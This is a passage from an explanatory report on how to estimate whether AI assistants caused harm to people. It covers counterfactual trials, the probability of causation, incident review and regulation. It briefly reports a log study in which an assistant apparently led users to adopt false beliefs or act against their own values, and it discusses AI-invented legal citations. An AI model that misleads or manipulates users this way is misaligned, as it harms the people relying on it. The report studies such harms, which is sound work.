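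A control group can narrow the range for a model that raises alerts. If the old model alerted doctors to a patient and the new one would not, similar patients in the control group show what happens without an alert. But if the new model raises alerts for patients who never received one in the trial, there is no evidence of what happens to such patients with an alert. An old trial is therefore more informative about an update that removes alerts than about one that adds them.

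Using the control group this way assumes that doctors act the same when the model raises no alert as they would without the model. Errors of omission violate that assumption, because doctors may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Chen and Oberst suggest testing the assumption by comparing the outcomes of patients for whom the model raised no alert with those of similar patients in the control group. If the outcomes differ, the assumption is false.

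The method works best for a tool that chooses from a short list of outputs, such as alert or no alert. Two language models rarely use the same words, so an evaluator has to decide whether "consider antibiotics" and "prescribe antibiotics" count as the same advice. In a conversation, the user's next question also depends on the previous answer, so the old records don't include what the user would have asked the new model.

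#### Why trust can change the result

People may respond differently to the same advice if they trust the new model more. Chen and Oberst allow for this by assuming that a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes when its advice is the same. In the example, the error rate with a more accurate model would then still be at most 15%, but it could fall to zero, because greater trust might improve any decision on which the model gives advice. For a less accurate model, the lowest possible error rate would remain 7%, and the old trial would give no useful upper limit.

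Automation bias is a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose both models give the same wrong advice in 60 of the 920 cases, and people followed it in 30 of them during the trial. If the new model's better reputation leads people to follow that advice in 45, they will make 15 more errors even though the advice is the same. Greater trust would also prevent some errors where the advice is right, but not necessarily as many as it causes.

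If the original trial includes two models that differ in accuracy, researchers can test the assumption by comparing outcomes in the cases where both models gave the same advice. If people did worse with the more accurate model, the assumption is false. A second model also makes it more likely that a later model's advice will match advice that somebody in the trial received. Righetti's trial cost $1.9 million, but he notes that most costs were fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

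#### Testing the cases where the models disagree

Higher accuracy alone is not enough reason to adopt a new model. In a simulated example from Chen and Oberst, two new models warn doctors about patients who may be developing a disease. Accuracy, calculated from their figures, is about 62.5% for the first model and 47.5% for the second, yet 48% of patients survive with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate model raises alerts for the most obvious cases, where an alert does little good, and misses patients whom an alert would have helped much more.

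A new trial can concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. Software runs both models on each new case before anyone sees the advice. It then shows the person the shared advice if the models agree, or one model's advice, picked at random, if they disagree.

Suppose the new model would raise the overall error rate in the earlier example from 10% to 10.5%. By the earlier sample-size formula, an ordinary trial would need about 58,000 unrelated cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. All the extra errors occur in the 8% of cases where the models disagree, so the error rate in those cases would rise from 37.5% to 43.75%. A trial limited to them would need about 970 cases in each group. The software would have to screen about 24,000 cases to find enough disagreements, but experts would need to check the decisions in fewer than 2,000.

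Because everyone sees advice from both models, this design measures the effect of the different advice while people's trust stays the same. To find out whether people check the advice less once they know they have the better model, an evaluator would still have to give each model to a separate group and tell each group which model it has.

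## Judging whether the assistant caused a single harm

An assistant that reduces errors overall can still have caused the error that injured a particular patient. In version A of the invented example at the start, people made 300 errors with the assistant, which caused 60 of them and prevented 80 others. A hospital investigating one of the 300 needs to know whether that error is among the 60, and the net effect doesn't show this.

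*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, which is all Ann needs to know to decide whether to take aspirin. If she takes it and recovers, she may wonder whether the aspirin was the reason. The trial can't settle that, because she might have been among the people who would have recovered anyway.

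### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which a defendant's action counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. An assistant therefore counts as a cause if the person would have decided correctly without it.

Whether the assistant caused the harm depends on what "without the assistant" means. Dawid and colleagues point out that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken three, taken a different painkiller, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Similarly, a lawyer without a chatbot might have searched a legal database or copied a paragraph from an old brief. The reviewer has to choose the alternative before asking what would have happened under it.

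Several causes can pass the test at once. In the shoulder case, the patient might have avoided lasting damage if the program had not distracted the radiologist, or if the surgeon had ordered new X-rays sooner. Both could be true, so the probabilities for different causes can add up to more than 100%. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the assistant was one of the causes instead of looking for a single cause.

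### The probability of causation

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the assistant, so a reviewer usually has to estimate the *probability of causation*, which is the chance that a harm that occurred with the assistant would not have occurred without it. Even a perfect randomized trial generally gives only a range for this probability.

In the earlier example of automation bias, people made errors in 60% of cases after wrong advice and in 40% of the same cases unaided. Of the 60 errors in every 100 cases with advice, at most 40 would have happened anyway, so the advice caused at least 20, or one third. It may have caused all 60, because the 60 cases people get right unaided could be the same 60 they get wrong with the advice.

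If *p*₁ is the error rate with the assistant and *p*₀ is the rate without it, the probability of causation is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or zero if that is negative,

and at most

(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or one if that is greater than one.

Suppose the error rate is 8% with an assistant and 10% without it. The probability that the assistant caused a given error could then be anywhere from zero to one. Among 1,000 cases, the 80 people who erred with the assistant might all have erred without it, in which case it prevented 20 other errors and caused none. Or it might have prevented all 100 errors that people would have made alone and misled 80 people who would have been right. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the error rates alone do not exclude it.

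#### When the range becomes a single figure

The lower limit is the exact probability of causation if the assistant never prevents an error. Everyone who would err alone then also errs with the assistant, so 40 of the 60 errors after wrong advice would have happened anyway, and the probability of causation is one third.

Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*. Dawid and colleagues consider it strong, perhaps too strong, because data can refute it but never confirm it. The 8% and 10% figures refute it, since an assistant that never prevents an error can't lower the error rate. The assumption is more believable, though not certain, for cases in which the advice was wrong.

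Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, propose a weaker assumption that allows for chance. A radiologist may spot a fracture on an X-ray one day and miss it on the same X-ray another day. They assume only that the exposure, here the wrong advice, never makes anyone *less* likely to err. Under this assumption, their formula puts the probability of causation in the 60% and 40% example between one third and two thirds.

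This method can also attribute bad luck to the assistant. Suppose a program has no effect on a radiologist who misses half of all such fractures. After a miss, a second attempt without the program would succeed half the time, so the method gives a 50% probability that the program caused the miss. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that their measure of harm includes this kind of variation, and suggest using an ineffective treatment as a benchmark. A reviewer who uses the method should report the figure for an ineffective assistant next to the figure for the real one.

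#### Using the details of the case

Kallus shows that recorded features of each case can narrow the range. For example, the assistant with the 8% error rate might help in common cases but do badly in rare ones.

| | Share of cases | Errors unaided | Errors with the assistant | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 90% | 10% | 6% | 0 |
| Rare cases | 10% | 10% | 26% | 62% |
| All cases | 100% | 10% | 8% | 0 |

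If the error under review occurred in a rare case, the assistant probably caused it, even though it reduces errors overall. The breakdown helps even when the reviewer doesn't know which kind of case it was. Of the 80 errors in every 1,000 assisted cases, the assistant caused at least 16, all in rare cases, so the chance that it caused an unclassified error is at least 20%. Without the breakdown, that lower limit would be zero.

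These calculations assume that the trial's error rates apply to the person under review. Dawid and colleagues warn that those rates may not apply if the person chose to use the treatment, because the choice is evidence about the person's situation. Someone who takes an aspirin probably has a worse headache than average, and a doctor who consults an optional assistant probably has a harder case.

### The dispute over counterfactual harm

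The probability of causation compares two outcomes for the same person, only one of which occurs. Researchers disagree about whether such comparisons should guide decisions.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose giving harm more weight than an equal amount of benefit. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but 10% of all patients given the second treatment die from it when they would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the first treatment, which never kills anyone who would have recovered.

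In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) make a similar argument about a drug trial in which 10% of patients who take the drug die, as do 10% of those who don't. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A patient who wanted it only for pain relief would have good reason to care which is true. Kallus likewise argues that a change with no average effect may still harm many people, so nobody should call it harmless on that basis.

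Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this with a definition that an experiment can test, under which a treatment harms a group of patients with the same known characteristics if they do worse on average with it. They object that a policy of giving extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. For example, a hospital that counted each caused error double would reject the assistant that causes 60 errors and prevents 80, since 120 is more than 80, and would then have 20 more errors than with the assistant. The hospital also could not check that the assistant caused those 60 errors, because version B of the example has the same totals and no harm.

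Dawid and Senn (2023) call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They argue that a doctor should choose whichever treatment gives patients with the same known characteristics the best chance of recovery.

Mueller and Pearl answer such doubts mainly with an example that combines a trial with a survey of what people choose for themselves. In the trial, 49% of men survived with a drug and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of men took the drug, and the survival rate was 70% both for those who took it and for those who didn't. They calculate that the drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%, percentages that couldn't be calculated from the trial alone.

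*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) gives the same warning without comparing two outcomes for one man. The men who chose the drug and survived make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). That equals the survival rate when everyone gets the drug, so the men who would have avoided it must all die if they receive it. By the same reasoning, the men who would have chosen it all die without it. A doctor could ask each man what he would choose. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, given the same data, both approaches detect harm in exactly the same situations, though they may weight it differently.

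*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) accepts that harm matters but objects to using "no treatment" as the standard of comparison, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Similarly, if the standard were always the unaided decision, a hospital that refused to use a life-saving assistant would look blameless.

Sarvet and Stensrud have the better argument about whether to deploy an assistant. A hospital can compare average results with and without the assistant within each recognizable group of patients, and switch it off for the groups that do worse with it. But someone reviewing a past injury has to ask what would have happened without the assistant. Dawid objects to using counterfactuals in decisions, but he, Musio and Murtas accept that there is currently no alternative to potential outcomes for studying what caused a known effect.

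### Doubled risk and loss of chance

In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the defendant's action probably caused the harm, meaning that it was more likely than not to have done so. The lower limit on the probability of causation is above one half when *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀, so experts and courts often use a doubled risk as a proxy for "more likely than not." In 1995, for example, a US appeals court rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the evidence did not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

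Advice that less than doubles the risk of an error may still probably have caused a particular error. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that when the risk has less than doubled, we just can't be sure the probability of causation exceeds 50%. For example, wrong advice that raises the error rate from 40% to 60% multiplies the risk by 1.5, but it could be responsible for anywhere from a third of the errors to all of them. A court can still reject the claim because the claimant has the burden of proof, but it should not conclude that the advice probably didn't cause the error. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who has to rule when the best evidence puts the probability between 40% and 80%.

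Sarvet and Stensrud mention a stricter reading of US malpractice law, under which a doctor is liable only if the bad outcome was certain to occur with the treatment and certain not to occur without it. Few claims about an assistant could meet that standard.

The more-likely-than-not rule can also leave a real harm without a remedy. Suppose a late diagnosis lowers patients' chance of survival from 40% to 25%. Of every 100 patients, 75 die instead of 60. If delay never saves anyone, it caused 15 of the 75 deaths, or 20%. Every family would lose in court because a 20% chance that the delay caused the death is below the 50% threshold.

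Some courts respond by treating the *loss of chance* as a harm in itself. In this example, a common method would award each family 15% of full compensation, because the patient lost 15 percentage points of survival chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington allowed a claim over a late lung cancer diagnosis that had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the UK's House of Lords narrowly rejected a similar claim from a patient whose chance had fallen from 42% to 25%.

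Someone bringing a claim against the maker of an assistant must also show that the advice caused the delay. If wrong advice caused one third of the late diagnoses, and the delay was as likely to kill those patients as the others diagnosed late, the advice caused about 7% of the deaths.

### Reviewing an incident

Four kinds of evidence can help a reviewer estimate what a person would have done without the assistant.

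| | Missed diagnosis | Invented citation | Security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | When the output appeared and whether the doctor opened it | Chat history, searches and drafts | Which lines the assistant wrote and who edited them |
| Judgment recorded beforehand | A draft report | A research memo or outline | A design document or earlier version |
| Replay by unaided peers | They read the same images | They research the same legal point | They write the same feature |
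| Base rates | How often doctors miss this condition alone | How often filings written without AI cite invented cases | How often unaided developers leave this flaw |
| What remains unknown | Whether this doctor would have looked further | What the lawyer would have cited instead | Whether the developer would have finished the feature |

Logs are most informative when they show that the assistant could not have affected a decision. If a doctor signed a report before opening the assistant's advice, the advice did not change it. A log showing that the doctor opened the advice first is much weaker evidence that the advice changed the report, because the doctor may have reached the same conclusion alone. Data on the steps between a cause and its effect can lower the upper limit on the probability of causation but leave the lower limit unchanged. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, the upper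 limit falls from 100% to 76%. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that even ideal data of this kind may narrow the range only modestly.

#### A missed dislocation

In the shoulder case, the program correctly identified a fracture, and the radiologist missed the dislocation next to it. If the radiologist had drafted a report before seeing the program's output, and that draft also left out the dislocation, it would be strong evidence that the program did not cause the miss. It would not be conclusive, because the radiologist may already have been relying on the program when writing the draft.

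If no such draft exists, the hospital could replay the case by mixing the X-rays into a normal day's work for other radiologists, since anyone who knew that the case had led to an investigation would look for a second injury. If 6 of 20 radiologists miss the dislocation without the program, the original radiologist may have had a 70% chance of finding it alone. That wouldn't make the program 70% likely to have caused the miss, because the result would be the same if the program had no effect. The replay therefore also needs a group who see the program's output.

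If 12 of 20 radiologists miss the dislocation with the program and 30% miss it without, the lower limit is (60 − 30) / 60, or 50%. With so few radiologists, the risk with the program could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3 times the risk without it, so the lower limit could be from zero to 77%. A larger replay would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still involve other radiologists, and the one in the case may have been more tired or more inclined to trust the program.

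#### Citations to cases that do not exist

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith* on a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, and did not need to, because lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI. Axis Intelligence's AI incident tracker nevertheless listed the case and gave generative AI as the system involved.

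A lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, since AI text can enter a brief through a web search or a colleague's draft. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (November 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case, which apparently came from an AI response to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory."

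An investigator could check the lawyer's search history and drafts, then put the same legal question to the assistants available at the time. If one of them repeatedly produced the same nonexistent case, it would almost certainly be the source. The investigator still wouldn't know what the lawyer would have written without it, since some law students in the trial of legal AI tools produced hallucinations without AI. Taken at face value, that trial's small counts put the lower limit on the probability that an error would not have happened without the assistant at 64% for o1-preview and zero for Vincent.

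Harm to the client has to be judged separately. If the arguments the Nebraska court removed would have failed even with genuine citations, the invented citations did not change the result of the appeal.

##### How many there are

The most widely used count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that analyzed the data. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) gives earlier totals of 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December 2025. Better detection might explain some of the growth, but the article argues that better detection should also have uncovered many more cases from earlier years.

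Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database counts court decisions rather than filings, mainly those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. It therefore omits invented cases that nobody noticed and false citations that people produced without AI.

Calculating an error rate would require dividing the count by the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which has probably grown quickly. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Estimating the net effect would also require the rate of false citations in comparable filings written without AI. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Without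 a chatbot, some might have filed a weaker argument with no citations, and others might have filed nothing.

Counts from different sources may also cover different problems. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a finding by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI affected at least 25 cases in those courts in 2026. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement, which is serious but is a different problem from an invented citation.

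#### A security flaw in assisted code

Suppose attackers intercept a company's data because its software accepts outdated encryption, and the developer wrote that part with GitHub Copilot. In Mousavi and colleagues' trial, 18 of 22 developers using Copilot left this flaw in their code, as did 19 of 22 working without AI. The lower limit on the probability of causation is zero. The upper limit is unusually informative because only three unaided developers avoided the flaw, so at most 3 of every 18 flawed programs written with Copilot, or 17%, would have been safe without it. Even if the true rate of the flaw among unaided developers were only 65%, about the lowest that fits the data, the upper limit would be 43%, so Copilot probably did not cause this flaw.

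The answer could be the opposite for a rarer flaw. If 1% of unaided developers and 4% of those using an assistant made a certain mistake, the assistant would be at least 75% likely to have caused any one instance among its users. The formula is not valid for the comparison of agents and people in *SWE-chat* because that comparison lacked random assignment.

The company's own records may be more useful than either figure. If the developer had chosen the same outdated setting in programs written before Copilot was available, the flaw would probably have occurred anyway. Running the original prompt repeatedly on the same version of the assistant would show how often it suggests the setting, but not whether the developer would have chosen it without help.

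The assistant may also have made the feature possible, as it apparently did for some developers on the trial's harder task. In that case, there would have been no flaw to exploit without Copilot, so Copilot passes the but-for test even if its code was no worse than anyone else's. If the company would otherwise have given the job to a more experienced colleague, the reviewer should ask whether that colleague would have made the same mistake.

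## What laboratories and regulators can require

Companies that make AI assistants learn about bad decisions mainly from incident reports, complaints and usage logs. Reports and complaints record some of the harms that occur with an assistant, and logs record how often people use it, but none of them shows how often the same harms occur without it.

Suppose people make 200,000 decisions with an assistant and 200,000 similar ones without one, and are more likely to report an error when they can blame a new product.

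| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Serious errors | 400 | 500 |
| Share of errors that people report | 10% | 2% |
| Reports | 40 | 10 |

The assistant reduced serious errors by a fifth, but anyone who compared the reports would think it had quadrupled them. The company could use its usage logs to calculate a rate of 2 reports per 10,000 assisted decisions, but that is a tenth of the true error rate, and the company would still have no rate for unaided decisions to compare it with.

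Reports can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, and a cluster of reports just after an update is a good reason to pause the update. A count of reports can even be enough to show that the assistant caused a harm, if that harm almost never happens without the assistant. If an update makes an assistant copy one patient's allergies into another patient's record, a hospital doesn't need a trial to identify the cause.

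### What laboratories have published about their users

The largest published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), uses logs instead of reports. The Anthropic-led team used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, their term for when an assistant leads people to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that are not their own, or act against their own values.

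The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720). The user appeared to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270), for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

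Unlike incident reports, these figures have a denominator, but the study has no counterfactual baseline. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to mention it. But as estimates of the harm Claude caused, the rates could be too high or too low. Someone who regretted a message Claude wrote might have sent a worse one alone, and people believed in conspiracies long before chatbots existed.

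The study also shows why complaints are a poor substitute. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and less often when they had acted and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would notice the regretted actions but count many of the false beliefs as successes.

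In the rated sample, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the new models caused the increase. Users might also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people might have started leaving ratings. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the older model for a few weeks, those changes would have affected both groups, and any difference between the groups would have been due to the model.

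Laboratories have shown that they can include a baseline in their studies. In OpenAI's study with Penda Health, a control group did not see the assistant's alerts, and in Anthropic's experiment with novice programmers, some participants worked without AI. Both studies covered specific tasks rather than the everyday decisions people discuss with a consumer chatbot.

### A staged release with a waiting group

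Companies already often release products in stages, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that these rollouts are an underused source of evidence and cost relatively little to study. Comparing people who have the product with those still waiting for it is most reliable if the laboratory chooses at random who gets it first.

Suppose a laboratory is about to release an assistant to 10,000 clinicians, who will use it for 4 million decisions a year. A random half start immediately and the rest wait six months. Before the release, the laboratory and the hospitals agree on which harm to count, how to detect it, how large an increase to tolerate and how to analyze the results, and they register this plan publicly. The plan should also state when an independent committee will review early results and which findings would end the wait or stop the release.

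During the six months, the laboratory can run the assistant on the waiting clinicians' cases without showing them its advice. This identifies the cases in which the advice would have been wrong, so evaluators can compare how clinicians did on such cases with and without the assistant. But the hidden advice may include a correct warning about a patient in immediate danger, so the plan should name someone outside the clinic who reads the most urgent warnings and can step in. Evaluators should record every intervention, because each one makes the waiting group's results look better than those of unaided practice.

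The laboratory then needs the hospitals to provide outcomes for everyone in both groups, including clinicians who had the assistant but never opened it.

| | Laboratory | Hospital, firm or employer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version gave the advice | Yes | Only if the laboratory discloses it |
| What the assistant advised | Usually, unless the contract forbids it | Usually, if it keeps the logs |
| What the person decided | Only if the decision appears in the product | Yes |
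| What happened to the patient or client | Rarely | Often |
| Decisions made without the assistant | No | Yes |
| The same fault at other customers | Yes | No |

To protect privacy, a hospital could replace patients' names with codes and send the outcomes to an independent analyst, who would match them to the laboratory's records. With a consumer chatbot, no hospital or employer can supply the outcomes, so the laboratory would have to survey users in both groups some weeks later, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its trial of personal advice. People in the waiting group might use a rival chatbot, in which case the trial would compare the new product with usual practice, not with unaided decisions.

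For later updates, the laboratory can give a random half of its users the new version while the others keep the old one. Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If the serious error rate starts at 0.20% and each of six updates adds 0.01 percentage points, the laboratory is unlikely to detect the change in any single comparison, but after the sixth update the rate is 30% higher than it was originally. One expert, speaking to Paskov and colleagues, called a similar difficulty a "boiling frog" problem. A laboratory can detect a gradual decline by keeping a small random group on the original version, or by regularly testing people with both the original and current versions on the same fixed cases.

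### Standards for trials and their reports

Most trials of language models so far have been too small to detect rare harms. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in bad outcomes from 0.2% to 0.25% takes 141,000 unrelated cases in each group.

Secrecy makes the evidence harder to judge. The teams behind three of the 16 studies did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company, although the researchers repeatedly tried to recruit more. Another expert complained that the documents companies publish about their models often leave out basic facts about a trial, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

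Even a well-reported trial may not measure what a regulator needs to know. A third expert pointed out that trials measure how well people use a model now, while a decision about release may depend on how they will use it after several years of practice. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single study can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rely on several studies with different designs. A regulator should therefore be wary of treating one successful trial by the maker as grounds for permanent approval.

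*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, May 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, the checklists for medical trials of AI, assume that the AI stays the same throughout. STREAM, a newer standard for reporting AI evaluations, excludes trials with human participants. The new guidelines cover topics that these leave out, including unauthorized use of AI in the control group and how people accepted or changed the AI's output.

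It also grades how far outsiders can check a trial. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they also share the data, code and other materials. At the third, an independent party also confirms that the code produces the reported results and that the researchers registered their plan before collecting data. The fourth requires evidence that the findings hold up when other people repeat the analysis or the study. For an assistant that could cause serious injury, a regulator could reasonably insist on the third level. This would include sharing the data, which may be impossible with confidential patient records, but the regulator could still have an independent party check the data and code in private.

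Kelly and colleagues propose a statistical significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This protects the public from companies that claim a benefit on weak evidence. But a trial would need about 1.7 times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting a harm, so harm could more easily go undetected. It would be better to apply the strict threshold to claims that an assistant is safe, tested against a non-inferiority margin, and a more lenient one to warnings of harm.

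### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed many of those requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and access to essential services, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Programming assistants and lawyers' research tools will usually fall outside both groups.

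#### Human oversight and monitoring

The Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. The current text of its rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. It does not require anyone to measure this over-reliance or to compare these people's decisions with unaided ones. A maker might try to comply with a warning and a training course, but the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training in AI, and those who received flawed advice still scored well below those who received sound advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among countries with similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

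Makers must also monitor their systems after release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from the use of the system, so it doesn't cover decisions made without the system. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the amended Act requires only guidance that includes a template, by September 2, 2027. The Commission could use that template to ask for the total number of assisted decisions and the error rate in a comparison group.

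Organizations that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months may be too short for a review of a missed cancer, which might come to light a year or more later.

The amended Act also lets makers test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, either alone or with the organizations that will use the systems. A laboratory and a hospital could use this provision to run a randomized trial, but it does not require them to include a control group.

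#### Serious incidents

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Fifteen days is too short to replay a case with other doctors, but the maker can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. Before informing the authorities, the maker must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule helps preserve the version needed for a replay.

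The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts a form of the but-for test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor therefore overlooks a condition they would otherwise have found easily.

However, the draft's test uses a properly working assistant as the baseline, rather than no assistant. Suppose a program fails to flag a dislocation that the radiologist would also have missed alone. If a flag would have alerted the radiologist, the failure is a cause under this test, even though the decision was no worse than it would have been without the program.

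The shoulder case could have the opposite result. The program correctly identified the fracture, and the radiologist may have stopped searching because of that finding. If the program's only purpose was to find fractures, it did not malfunction. Since the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, the maker could argue there was nothing to report. The draft also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, but a maker would struggle to call automation bias unexpected when the Act warns of it.

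AI systems that are medical devices are largely exempt from Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires their makers to report only violations of fundamental rights. The makers report injuries under the EU's medical device law, which requires a report when a causal link is "reasonably possible."

The reporting duty also has little practical effect so far. It formally began to apply in August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

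For many systems in which one company makes both the model and the product, reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. The AI Office can order these companies to give it access to their systems and to keep data it needs to check compliance, which could include logs they would otherwise delete.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The condition does not require evidence that busy doctors actually do this review.

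For certain radiology software that marks or assesses suspicious areas, the FDA requires makers to test whether people read the images better with the software than without it. Radiologists usually read the same images both ways. This test provides a baseline before the product is sold, but not in the hospitals that later use it.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if the available information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how people interact with them, but the request imposed no new duties.

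In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring medical devices took effect in June 2025, but they contain no general requirement for a comparison with unaided practice. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a program in which companies work through regulatory problems with the agency. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

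| Rules | Comparison with unaided practice | Link that triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | Established, or reasonably likely |
| EU medical device law | No general requirement | Established, or reasonably possible |
| US medical device rules | Required for some radiology software before sale | The device may have caused or contributed to the harm |
| British medical device rules | No general requirement | The incident led or might have led to serious harm, directly or indirectly |

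Low reporting thresholds make sense for an early warning system, because a regulator who waited for proof would often act too late. But they also mean that the number of reports is not a reliable measure of how many people AI harmed.

### Objections to requiring comparisons

Companies can object that trials are expensive. Righetti's trial of AI in biology cost $1.9 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford but a small company might not. A staged release avoids much of the cost of recruiting people, although someone still has to collect the outcomes. Regulators could lower costs for small companies by letting them share a control group and a set of fixed cases. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that shared tasks would bring large savings.

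A more serious objection is that a waiting group deprives people of a useful tool. In the example of the 10,000 clinicians, the waiting half make a million decisions in six months. If the assistant prevents five serious errors per 10,000 decisions, waiting results in 500 errors that it would have prevented. If it causes five per 10,000, waiting avoids 500 errors, and the comparison should show that the assistant is harmful. Without a waiting group, a harmful assistant might remain in use for another three years and cause 6,000 more errors.

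Suppose those are the only two possibilities, and *p* is the chance that the assistant is harmful. The waiting group prevents more errors than it costs if:

6,500*p* > 500(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above about 7%. The threshold would be higher if hospitals would soon discover the harm another way, and lower if a harmful assistant would stay in use for longer. When earlier trials have shown a clear benefit, making people wait is hard to justify. The independent committee's early checks can end the wait as soon as the benefit is clear.

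Delaying a new tool is also easier to justify than withdrawing one that people depend on. If the laboratory can supply only half the clinicians at first, choosing that half at random adds no further delay and may be fairer than giving priority to the customers who pay most.

Companies may also say that they update their models so often that the evidence will be out of date by the time it is ready. Frequent updates are a reason to keep comparing versions after release, but a weak reason to skip the unaided baseline. A series of version comparisons is more informative if it includes an unaided baseline, even an old one.

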